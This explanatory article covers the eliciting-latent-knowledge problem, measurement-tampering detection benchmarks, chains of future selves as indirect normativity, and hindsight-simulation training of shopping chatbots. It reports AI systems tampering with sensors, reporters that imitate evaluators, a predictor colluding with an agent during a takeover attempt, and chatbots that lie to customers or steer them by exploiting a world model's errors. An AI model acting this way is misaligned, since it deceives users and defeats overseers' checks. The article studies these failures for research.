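In a real network, translation would be harder than looking up one entry. The report describes a hypothetical predictor that records what is at every point in space, so the translator would have to search those points for the diamond. The predictor's concepts might also have no simple counterpart in human language.

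### Attempts to favor the direct translator

ARC considers adding training examples that would fool an ordinary viewer, by having a person operate the vault and try to trick people watching the footage. The operator knows what happened and can label the examples correctly, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer makes mistakes on them. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough viewer may get them right. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, this reporter can check for all hundred. It would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands, and the operator can't produce examples of such tampering.

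Another idea is to favor simpler reporters, because looking up the diamond's state in the predictor seems simpler than simulating a person's reasoning. However, the lookup becomes more complicated as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, while human reasoning does not.

A third idea is to penalize the reporter during training for waiting until the predicted footage is ready. The predictor may have to determine whether the thief takes the diamond before it can determine what later footage will show. The ARC report's counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter penalized for waiting could learn to say at this point that the diamond is safe.

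In early 2022, ARC invited the public to propose better methods. It received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, but ARC's *ELK prize results* notes that most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered. ARC rejects a method if it can describe a plausible situation, however unlikely, in which the method fails, so its counterexamples do not show that these methods would fail on the networks people actually build.

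Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of the argument about training data in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world. Their counterpart to the human simulator is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator believes to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

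Perfect labels may lead to a bad outcome, but they don't guarantee one. The second result also applies only to training that doesn't favor any of several equally capable agents, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network to choose between them. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, which avoids the translation problem that worries ARC.

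### Would more cameras be enough?

A simpler response is to install more sensors and protect them better. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. It may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. They also think it's dangerous to depend on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. A person who visits the vault and writes a report is another sensor. In the worst case, the system could incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself.

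The Alignment Research Center post *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers using extra sensors to catch tampering. The owner could keep some sensors out of the predictor's training data and show their readings only to the people who label the examples. But a human simulator could infer what those sensors would show and answer accordingly. The owner could also train the predictor to forecast readings from sensors that were never installed. The right forecast would then be unclear, because a capable system might have found and tampered with any sensor that did exist.

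An investigator who experiments on a room after the fact, and judges it by how quickly an experiment can produce suspicious readings, can find the most heavily rigged room the least suspicious. In the post's example, tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. Exposing 200 steps of tampering therefore takes 10 steps, while exposing 3,100 takes 300, which is longer than a simple tampering attempt from scratch.

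The same post grants that extra sensors and experiments may work in practice, and there is a good case that they often would. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a 2023 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that failed tampering tends to leave evidence. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the videos disagree, whereas if it tries to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras show an empty pedestal. The post also argues that many jobs have concrete results that are easy to measure soon afterwards, such as whether a power plant is generating electricity or just buying and reselling it.

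Extra sensors help more when they are independent. Suppose a random plan has a 10% chance of fooling each of five sensors. If the chances are independent, only 1 plan in 100,000 fools them all, though a search through a million plans would still find about ten that do. If all five sensors send their data through the same computer, a plan can fool them all by taking over that computer. The forum post *some hacky elk ideas* makes the related point that sensors kept out of training work best when faking their readings requires separate work from faking the other sensors' readings.

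For the storeroom robot, a second camera by the fire exit and an occasional visit would probably be enough. ARC's argument concerns systems that can find plans their owners would never think of. Even Redwood's more practical approach adds to the sensors a tampering detector trained on their readings.

### Tests on language models

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) builds a version of the vault out of short Python programs. Each program starts with a list containing a "Diamond" object, then a protector and a robber each take a few actions. The last three lines serve as sensors, printing the greatest shine of any object in the list, the greatest hardness, and a text description of the list's contents. In one example of tampering, the robber takes the diamond, but the list still contains an equally hard rock, and the program has overwritten the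 code that reports the shine and the description. All three readings then indicate a diamond.

The team trained a language model with 350 million parameters, small by today's standards, to predict the readings. It gave a higher score to a random positive reading than to a random negative one 97% of the time. For predicting whether all three readings would be positive, the figure was 93%. The remaining task was to use the same network to tell real diamonds from fakes. For this, the researchers had 5,000 simple programs in which the readings were always right, and 20,000 harder ones for which they withheld the true answers. In a tenth of the harder programs, the diamond was gone but all three readings were positive.

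The most successful method overall used failed tampering. In some of the harder programs, the three readings disagreed, which suggested that something had interfered with them. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations, to distinguish these programs from the simple ones. The probe could sometimes also identify programs in which the tampering had fully succeeded.

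The team ran similar tests on three other datasets. This probe did best on two of them but did worse than the simplest methods on the third, judging whether code was correct. On most of the datasets, it did much worse than a probe trained on the true answers. For the diamond programs, the paper contradicts itself about how much of that gap remained.

A reporter trained on easy cases may not be honest in hard ones. In one of the other datasets, each example was a story about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may plan to fool the auditors instead. Probes trained only on the simple stories did worse than chance at telling real profits from faked ones, tending to score the fakes higher. The researchers attribute this to some feature that separated real from fake in the opposite direction to what the probes had learned from the simple stories.

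These experiments also leave out the search. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, whereas the search in the vault would look for plans that get past the detector.

Fairly good evidence supports the basic premise that networks can contain information their outputs do not express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that a language model's activations can indicate whether a statement is true even when the model's text is misleading. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a study of how a video model represents actions and their outcomes, describes experiments with "quirky" language models, which researchers had trained to make systematic errors whenever a cue such as the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers could often still recover the right answer.

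More recent work has added test cases and training methods. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) released three families of models trained to hide something when asked about it directly: a secret word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. Researchers know these secrets, so they can use the models to compare methods for eliciting them. These test cases are easier than the vault in one respect, because people already have words for everything the models are hiding.

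The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a model on judgments of varying quality and tells it how good each judge is. The model is then prompted to answer as it would for an ideal judge. This training encourages the model to represent the difference between what a weak judge believes and what a better one would. But if a tampering plan would fool every judge in the training data, the data do not determine what the ideal judge would say about it.

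Redwood's post also considers running a tampering detector before an action is taken. A model would predict the sensor readings, the detector would check the plan for tampering, and an overseer would see both results before deciding whether to allow the action. This is possible in principle because none of the detection methods in the 2023 study needed the real sensor readings from the plan they were checking. However, predictions that are accurate on average might still fail in rare cases, the worst of which would be an attempt by the AI to take control. The post warns that if the predictor and the agent colluded, the predictions could fail during just such an attempt, and the detector would then add little protection.

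## Judging the far future through a chain of future selves

An honest reporter's answers could show the vault's owner that a plan will lose the diamond. They would help less with a plan whose main effects come a century later, because the owner may not know which effects are good. For example, Christiano, Cotra and Xu write that deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally might take concepts that nobody has yet. The reporter they hope to build handles only questions whose answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening, which excludes "How good are the consequences of this action?"

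An appendix to the 2021 report proposes avoiding this by having the rater judge only the next day or so. The rater picks which predicted person to trust with the judgments after that, and that person picks someone in turn. This is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, in which designers describe a process for working out what is good, rather than writing down the answer themselves, and the AI pursues whatever that process would conclude.

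Christiano had already described a goal of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to a terrible outcome if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. It relied on a computer program that would take an extremely long time to run. In the comments on ARC's announcement of the 2021 report, he explained that even an AI able to gain power might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The newer version needs only predictions about people in the real world.

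### How the chain works

The AI considers many actions and predicts the world each would lead to, including the people in it, some of whom are later versions of the rater. The rater asks the reporter about these people, such as whether they have eaten, whether anyone is hurt, and whether an apparent future self is really the rater or an actor in front of a camera. The rater then picks the person whose decisions they would trust most. This is usually tomorrow's self, but a rater who is about to die, or who knows someone wiser, can pick another person. The AI predicts whom that person would pick from the same set of worlds, and repeats this many times. It then scores each action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

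Suppose a factory owner has to decide on Monday whether her AI should put toxic waste in a sealed mine or in guarded tanks. A leak would take 80 years to appear, and she knows no geology. A three-step chain might go as follows.

1. The owner compares predicted versions of herself on Tuesday. One has slept, eaten and started reading about rock. The other missed dinner because the AI left a door unlocked and she spent the evening with the police. She picks the first.
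2. The AI predicts whom the chosen Tuesday self would pick for Wednesday. One candidate has spent the day with a geologist she already trusted, the other with a salesman for the mine. The AI predicts that she would pick the one who saw the geologist.
3. The AI predicts that this Wednesday self would pick a Thursday self who has checked the geologist's claims with a second expert. The AI can't tell which site the Thursday self would consider safer. It can tell that she would want to be able to move the waste if the choice turned out badly, so it predicts a score of 7 out of 10 for the tanks and 4 for the sealed mine.

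When the AI fills the tanks on Monday, only Monday's owner has judged anything. She judged whether she would be fed and rested on Tuesday, and everything after that is predicted. A realistic chain would be far longer, because learning geology takes more than three days.

The third step shows why Christiano, Cotra and Xu think the predictions might be feasible. The AI mostly has to keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf and hold that influence until they decide how to use it. The researchers don't expect it to know in any detail what people will think in the distant future, but it can predict that people will be unhappy to find themselves powerless without knowing what they would have done with the power. A rival AI seeking power for itself would have to reason about future copies of itself, which would gain resources for still later copies. The researchers hope that an equally capable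 AI could reason about a chain of people in much the same way.

The example leaves out chance. In reality, the owner would choose between probabilities, such as a 99% chance of a good Tuesday and a 1% chance of an injury. The possible Tuesday selves might then disagree about whom to trust on Wednesday, and the AI would need a rule for combining their preferences. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think such a rule can be found but do not give one.

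### What the proposal assumes

Besides a reporter that answers honestly about predicted futures, the appendix lists four assumptions:

- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People can accept a future in which AI systems take care of the basics, by today's moral views, and mostly wait for later generations to work out the rest. Doing so does not stop the AI from gathering resources.
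- The AI can reason about what people want, and what future people will say, at least as well as the report itself does.
- The people in the chain are reasonable and can follow reasoning of that difficulty too.

The honest reporter may be the hardest part to get. In the report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that any method could produce one that works even in the worst case.

The safety assumption is also demanding, because the AI has to protect people while competing with others that don't. And waiting only works when a decision can be postponed. If both the tanks and the mine were permanent, the AI would need the detailed verdict, which nobody expects it to predict.

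Small mistakes could also add up. If each daily handover had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going irreparably wrong, a ten-year chain of 3,650 handovers would have about a 3% chance of avoiding such a failure. The paper acknowledges this danger but considers it unavoidable. People already shape who they will be tomorrow by what they do today, and hope to become someone with good judgment. The 3% figure is too pessimistic for ordinary errors, because a person can notice yesterday's mistake and correct it. It is more accurate for errors that also damage the ability to notice them.

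### An advertisement that works five years later

A daily check can miss this kind of damage. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Every day in between looks normal. If the AI asks the viewer at the end of the chain, the viewer will say that a world full of paperclips is a great success.

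The reporter would not expose the marketer. It can distinguish people who are safe from people who only look safe on camera, but it may describe as chance anything the rater has no concepts for. It therefore doesn't separate random influences from a plan that works in a way the rater can't understand.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu propose to use the fact that such manipulation is rare unless someone carefully selects for it. Suppose the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and has no preference among them today. Of the 1,000 future selves, 999 would give the paperclip world 0 out of 10 and one would give it 10. An AI that consults only the self who saw the marketer's choice gets a 10, while an AI that averages over all 1,000 gets 0.01. Averaging doesn't require anyone to discover how the advertisement works, or even that it was manipulative.

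To do this, the AI must work out what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently. This is manageable when the AI is choosing between its own advertisements, because it predicts the results of each one anyway. It is harder when the marketer is another AI, whose options it may be unable to list. It would then have to estimate in general terms how people turn out when nobody is steering them, which the report calls "plausible but far from certain". The report describes the whole approach to manipulation as a current best guess that would take much more work to make precise.

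In the comments on ARC's announcement, the forum contributor Wei Dai asked what would happen if many AIs agreed on a shared goal and all advertised for it. The question partly rested on a misunderstanding, because the averaging covers the advertisements an AI might have chosen, not the goals it might have had. But Christiano saw a related problem with only two manipulators. If both promote paperclips and either advertisement is enough, replacing one leaves the average at 10. The AI would have to vary both choices together. Christiano did not know whether this case was realistic, but he thought a method that failed here would probably fail in more ordinary cases too.

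Wei Dai also asked why the averaging would not remove good arguments. If one conversation in 1,000 with a friend would rightly change someone's mind, the other 999 selves outvote the one who heard it. Christiano agreed that the method would filter out any influence that greatly changes a person's values, unless the person specifically wants it. People can choose in advance to hear a friend's arguments, much as they choose to eat food rather than a random arrangement of atoms. If they can't tell whether the friend is helping or manipulating them, the method does not help. They could think alone until they are wise enough to tell, talk only to people they trust, or commit early to not using powerful AI advisers.

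This is a considerable drawback, because the chain is meant to let people grow wiser than today's rater, and people often learn from arguments they did not know they wanted to hear.

### Future people who are easy to please

The AI might also manipulate people itself. If it gets a high score whenever future people are happy with what it did, changing those people may be easier than doing the work, especially if the work means making money in a competitive economy.

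The report responds by separating the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. Suppose that in one future the AI has spent years gathering resources for people to use, and they rate their situation 7 out of 10. In another, the AI has gathered nothing but has talked everyone into contentment, and they rate theirs 10. If residents rate their own futures, the second scores higher. If people from the first future judge the second instead, they might give it 2, and making its residents more content would not raise that score. The judges would learn about the other future from predicted footage and the reporter's answers. The report describes this as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Everitt proposed in 2018.

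Separation protects the score only if the judges themselves are sound. Their preferences may also differ from those of anyone in the future they are judging. The report mentions this among several "serious complications" but says the basic idea can probably work.

In the comments under ARC's post, Wei Dai pointed out that the last person in the chain will be busy with their own life and may have no opinion about what an AI should do today. Telling a simulated copy about today's decision would reveal to the copy that it isn't living in the real world. He also doubted that an AI could say much about people in futures it considers very improbable.

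Christiano replied that the people in the chain should closely resemble those who will really exist, and that ideally each would only say what they want to happen next, leaving the AI to work out the rest. For example, if the last people want to build a city and the AI can't do it because it failed to save resources decades earlier, their predicted disappointment counts against that early failure, so the AI chooses a different course today. The people in the prediction never have to grade the whole history, or even know that anything went wrong.

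But some of the future selves may become wise enough to notice that the AI made a mistake early on. If they report it, the AI will choose another course and they will never exist, so they might prefer to keep quiet. For this reason, Christiano did not think the strong form of his scheme could work, and he said it was unclear what to do about it. If people favor any future that looks like their own, the AI loses its incentive to gather resources for them. He saw no way to restore that incentive without giving up the separation that protects against manipulation.

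### A slightly different atmosphere

Averaging over possible futures can also give the wrong answer when there is no manipulator. Suppose a small change in the composition or pressure of the air would make people lose their reason, too gradually for an outside observer to notice. If the AI imagines 100 atmospheres and people go mad in 95 of them, the average mostly reflects the judgments of mad people. The sane people breathing ordinary air then look like an anomaly that someone must have engineered. Averaging doesn't distinguish a rare condition that people need in order to think clearly from a rare condition that a manipulator has chosen.

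One proposed response is to let arguments override the average. The AI should favor conditions like those people have lived in historically, even if it doesn't know why, for example, a different atmosphere would harm them. It should not simply favor whatever would happen if it did nothing, because other AIs may be manipulating people even then. When unsure, it could shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly.

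They consider this easier than dealing with the advertisement, because the air isn't designed to outwit anyone and a slow, cautious approach may be enough. They also see it as a general challenge of rapid technological change rather than one specific to AI alignment. Still, someone has to decide which features of the past to preserve. That decision is easy for air, but it is less obvious whether people deliberate better with the news sources, schools and social circles they happen to have had.

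### The proposal since 2021

Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote the appendix mainly to show that a reporter limited to clear questions might be enough, and they hoped to return to the subject in more detail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post on ARC's site that gives only its author's views, describes this as the most neglected part of ARC's work. ARC now focuses on estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically by analyzing the model's internals instead of sampling its behavior. Using such estimates to train an AI still requires a mathematical definition of which outcomes are good.

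The author thinks the most plausible kind of indirect normativity is the local version, in which an AI keeps its user safe, helps the user learn, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. He thinks the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good is a real technical problem, and he expects that ARC won't be able to test solutions for years. A method for detecting when an outcome looks good for the wrong reasons would help, but he writes that he can't begin to explain how one would work.

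## Simulated outcomes of a chatbot's advice

The chain of future selves is still only a proposal, and it reaches decades ahead. Researchers at Princeton University have tried something much smaller with chatbots, looking ahead only as far as a purchase. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes their training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. An evaluator, either a person or another language model, rates a conversation only after a user has acted on the chatbot's advice and a world model has simulated the result.

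Shopping chatbots usually get their ratings at the end of the conversation, before the customer knows how the purchase turned out. In one of the study's scenarios, a simulated customer needs a TV with 8K resolution and can see the prices of three TVs but not their features. All three are 4K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them were 8K, and the customer bought the cheaper one for $1,021. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that none of the three met the requirement, and the customer bought nothing.

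A customer who rates the first conversation immediately has every reason to be pleased with it. But the customer misjudges what will happen next, and much of the information they base that prediction on comes from the chatbot they are rating. Lang and colleagues studied a different problem, in which raters misjudge what has already happened because they see only part of it.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

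Suppose the conversation ends at step k and the customer then acts for N more steps. The value of what follows is

U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t), summed from t = k to t = k + N

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the customer's action and r is the reward the customer gets from them. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Let EU(s, z) be the average of U when the world is in situation s and the customer leaves the conversation in state of mind z. The state of mind matters because it determines what the customer buys.

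The *foresight value* is what the customer expects at the end of the conversation:

V_foresight = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs b(s | z)

The *expected hindsight value* replaces the customer's beliefs with those of the world model:

V_hindsight = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs P(s | w)

Here w is the information the world model has. The chatbot's words can change z, and with it the customer's beliefs. Researchers can prevent those words from changing w by keeping the conversation out of it. If the world model is a language model, that means leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

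In the TV scenario, suppose a TV with the required 8K resolution is worth 1, a TV without it −1, and no purchase 0. After the false claim, the customer might be 95% sure that the TV has 8K resolution, which gives a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model's probability is 10%, the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0 either way, so it ranks below the false claim under foresight but above it under hindsight.

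Training never computes these averages directly. It simulates one outcome at a time, shows it to the evaluator and learns from many such judgments.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two amounts of information an evaluator can receive. With *partial hindsight*, the evaluator learns a limited set of facts, such as whether the purchased TV has the required feature, while *oracle hindsight* gives them the full set, including facts about items the customer did not buy. A simulated outcome could be wrong in either case.

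### The simulated shops

The shopping scenarios covered ten kinds of product, such as laptops and refrigerators. Each product had eight attributes, and its description could confirm, deny or leave out each one, which allowed 3⁸ = 6,561 different descriptions. The customer could never see the attributes, and in some scenarios could not see the prices either.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small open-weight models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided at each whether to buy one of three items or nothing, and then judged which store had served it better. In the main experiments it was also the world model. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each chatbot. They used 10,000 for training, which involved no human judgments, and 1,000 for validation, then tested the results on 1,200 other scenarios.

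To check whether the language model was a good stand-in for people, the researchers gave each of ten training scenarios to 30 participants. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten in about 5% of such tests. The participants also seem to have chosen a store right after the conversations, so the check provides little evidence about whether the model reacts to outcomes as people do.

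The study measures success by *true utility*, which is 1 for a purchase with the required feature, −1 for one without it and 0 for no purchase, as in the TV example. If the customer also cares about price, the utility of a suitable purchase is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable TV was available for $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

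The researchers trained the chatbots in two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a reward model, as in the 2017 work on clips, while direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot to fit the comparisons without one. These are the PPO results for Llama-2-7B, with customers' satisfaction ratings converted to the same scale of −1 to 1:

| What the evaluator learned before judging | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
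|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but did much worse than if they had bought nothing. True utility fell during training while satisfaction rose. Results were similar with DPO, where true utility was −0.51 for immediate feedback, 0.18 for partial hindsight and 0.23 for oracle hindsight. The oracle figures come from the study's first version, in which Liang and colleagues also report that immediate feedback did significantly more harm with PPO than with DPO.

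#### How wrong were the simulations?

The row for the chatbot's own model is the study's main evidence that a poor world model is good enough. Liang and colleagues write that this smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, yet true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. However, they give no accuracy figure for either model, so the result doesn't show how much error the method can tolerate. The kind of error also matters, because if the small model misjudged whether a TV had 8K resolution equally often for every TV, its mistakes would add noise without favoring any purchase.

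The two 2025 versions of the study also describe the main experiment differently. In the January version, Liang and colleagues wrote that after the customer's decision "the system provides ground truth information about the outcome". In the June version, they wrote that the world model simulates the outcome. The utilities for partial hindsight with the 70B model are the same in both. If the evaluator was told the truth about the purchased item, the main results show the value of knowing outcomes, but not of forecasts that may be wrong.

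#### What the customer never finds out

A chatbot trained with partial hindsight can still mislead by omission. In one failure the study reports, a customer who could not see the prices wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three machines had such racks, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot said that only the $950 machine qualified, and the customer bought it.

The racks really were adjustable, so a report on the purchased machine would have looked fine, and the customer had no way to learn about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices. Lang and colleagues' analysis of partial views also applies here.

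Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper machine, but it raised true utility only slightly. Liang and colleagues conclude that people's wrong predictions, rather than their limited view, caused most of the harm. That seems right for these shops, where one fact about the purchased item determines most of the utility. It may not hold when the main harm of advice is that the user never hears about a better option, as in choosing a career or medical treatment.

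#### Restaurants, courses and other tests

The researchers built two more settings in the same way. In one, the chatbot recommends restaurants, which differ in attributes such as pasta freshness and service quality. In the other, it recommends online courses, which differ in attributes such as certification and the instructor's background. In the version of the study published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues report that hindsight simulation substantially improved on immediate feedback across the three settings.

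The new settings differ from the shops more in subject than in how hard the outcomes are to forecast. A real diner's opinion of the service depends on the evening and the diner, but in the study it is one of eight written attributes, each with three possible descriptions, as in the shops.

The effects of training carried over to some tasks unrelated to shopping. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models choose true answers over false ones, the chatbots trained with hindsight did better than the original models, and those trained on immediate feedback did worse. The pattern was similar on HaluEval, a test of whether models can tell if a text contains made-up information. For summaries, the original Llama-3-8B was right 58% of the time, the version trained on immediate feedback 51%, and the version trained with hindsight 60%. None of the three was good at this, since guessing would give about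 50% if the answers were evenly split. Training on immediate feedback lowered accuracy by more than training with hindsight raised it.

### Two hundred shoppers

The study's main test with people had 200 participants, recruited online and paid $1.10 each for about five minutes. In each of ten shopping scenarios from the test set, ten people consulted a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten others consulted one trained with partial hindsight.

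The researchers gave participants a requirement, such as a TV with 8K resolution. Participants could ask about that feature or the price, and received answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They then bought an item or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no further information. Everyone then gave a second rating, called the hindsight rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

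| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were nearly identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that gave better advice. People's first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well those people did, but first ratings of the other chatbot did. The researchers also found false information in the answers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback in 80% of the scenarios, and found none in the other chatbot's answers.

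The differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance within these ten scenarios. But everyone who asked a chatbot the same question in a scenario got the same prepared answer, so the study covers few answers from each chatbot. Participants were also shopping for imaginary products with imaginary money.

Participants rated the finished chatbots, and their ratings were not used for training. The information they received about their purchases was true because it came from the scenario's description of the item. The study is therefore a fair test of whether hindsight training led to better advice, but it doesn't test whether people give useful ratings when the outcome they see is simulated and may be wrong.

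### Can a chatbot profit from the simulator's mistakes?

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead anyone, because the model's errors "are not dependent on the AI output".

The chatbot's descriptions of a product do not affect the simulated outcome. If the world model is too pessimistic about a certain TV, it will predict the same disappointment however much the chatbot praises the TV, because the simulation does not take the conversation as input. With immediate feedback, the same praise would raise the customer's expectations and therefore the rating. Hindsight simulation removes that reward, provided that training the chatbot does not also change the world model.

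The chatbot's words do affect which item the customer buys, however, and the simulation depends on that. If the evaluator cares only about outcomes, the average score of a conversation is

score = Σ P(customer buys x | conversation) × simulated value of x, summed over the options x

The chatbot can make the customer more likely to choose the option with the highest simulated value, but it cannot change the values themselves. If those values are wrong, training rewards the chatbot for steering customers toward the wrong option.

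Consider a constructed example with two options and a world model that is wrong about both:

| | Buyers truly satisfied | Buyers satisfied in simulation | True utility | Simulated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 90% | 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Option B | 50% | 80% | 0.0 | 0.6 |

A chatbot that sends everyone to B gets a simulated score of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for one that sends everyone to A. Training therefore favors B, even though 500 out of 1,000 real customers would be dissatisfied with B and only 100 with A.

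The same thing happens when the evaluator compares two stores, as in the study. Suppose one store's chatbot recommends A, the other's recommends B, and the evaluator prefers the store whose customer ended up satisfied. In simulation, only the buyer of B is satisfied in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of comparisons, and only the buyer of A in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The rest are ties. The store that recommends B therefore wins 73% of the comparisons that have a winner, whereas with true outcomes it would win only 10%.

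In this example, the chatbot can favor B by mentioning it first and describing its real advantages at greater length, without distorting the forecast or saying anything false. As with the vault's search, this takes no intent to deceive. The example is a simple case of *model exploitation*, in which training selects a policy that is better according to the world model but worse in reality.

The world model's errors reverse the ranking only if they differ enough between the two options. If it underestimated both by 30 percentage points, A would still come out ahead. Instead, it underestimates A by 30 points and overestimates B by 30, which turns A's true lead of 40 points into a deficit of 20. Running more simulations would not help, since it would only measure the wrong percentages more precisely.

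A chatbot might also lie to steer the customer's choice. If it falsely says that A lacks a required feature, the customer buys B and, with partial hindsight, never learns the truth about A. The world model then simulates a better outcome for B than the real one, and the lie goes unpunished. Even oracle hindsight would help only if the facts it added were true.

The conversation can also influence the rating more directly, because the evaluator remembers it when seeing the simulated outcome and rates the service as a whole. A chatbot could lower the customer's expectations, or be so pleasant that the customer forgives a bad purchase. Keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt doesn't prevent this. A clearly failed purchase probably outweighs a friendly tone, as the hindsight ratings in the human study suggest, but a milder disappointment may not.

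### What the theorem covers

The study includes a theorem in support of hindsight, but it concerns a different kind of error. An evaluator can watch only a limited number of steps after the conversation, and the theorem limits the damage from ignoring the rest. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, then cutting off the future after N steps changes the difference in value between two chatbots by at most

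γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this limit is about 6.3 for ten steps and 0.09 for fifty. The theorem uses the limit to show that, with a long enough horizon, the evaluator's probability of preferring one outcome to another comes as close as desired to what it would be if the evaluator could see the entire future. It assumes that the evaluator chooses according to the same kind of formula as in the 2017 work on clips.

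The limit has no term for errors in the outcomes the world model predicts. In the January version, Liang and colleagues say hindsight evaluation uses outcomes from "actual world rollouts", and they assume that people can accurately judge the rewards they received. In a footnote to the June version, they treat the person and the AI as sharing a world model, though the two may hold different beliefs about the current situation. The definition of expected hindsight value averages over the AI's beliefs but does not require them to be accurate.

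In the example with options A and B, a single purchase determines the customer's satisfaction. There is no later reward to cut off, so the error the theorem limits is zero, but training still selects the worse option.

A guarantee for simulated outcomes would need an additional term to account for simulation error. If each option's simulated value can be wrong by up to ε, the difference between two options can be wrong by up to 2ε. A's true lead over B is 0.8 on the utility scale, so A is guaranteed to come out ahead only if ε is below 0.4. In the example ε is 0.6, so B could come out ahead.

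According to the June abstract, the theoretical result holds even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. This is true of the narrower claim that the chatbot's words cannot influence the forecast, but it does not imply that the chatbot will learn to give good advice.

Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI systems become more capable, because better world models will simulate outcomes more accurately. This is reasonable, and in the example a sufficiently accurate model would put A ahead again. They also say that the world model must be capable but need not be aligned with human values. This is harder to accept, because an AI that preferred customers to buy B could bring that about by making B's simulated outcomes look good.

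### Checking simulations against real users and outcomes

Later work on simulated users suggests where such errors come from. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, trains a world model to predict how users will respond to recommended items. When the researchers changed a user's past five-star ratings in a favorite category to one star, the model's predicted interest in related items fell sharply, as it should. They attributed 48% of the model's mistakes, the largest category, to choices that are inherently random or depend on circumstances the model can't see.

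Random errors tend to cancel out over many simulated users, but errors caused by hidden circumstances may not. For example, people who buy a certain laptop may travel more than the model assumes. The system also predicts engagement rather than benefit, and a customer who responds eagerly to a recommendation may regret it a month later.

Comparing simulated users with real ones can reduce such errors. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) starts from a real conversation and a written description of the user. Several language models each simulate the user from that description, and judges compare the simulated behavior with the real behavior and explain where they differ. Another model then uses these explanations to revise the description. This could make the simulated customer's decisions more realistic, but it would not correct a wrong forecast of how well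 a product works in the customer's home.

Liang and colleagues also suggest adapting simulated outcomes to individual users, because the same purchase can suit one person and disappoint another. In the A/B example, this would help if the 10% of buyers who dislike A shared a trait the simulation could take into account.

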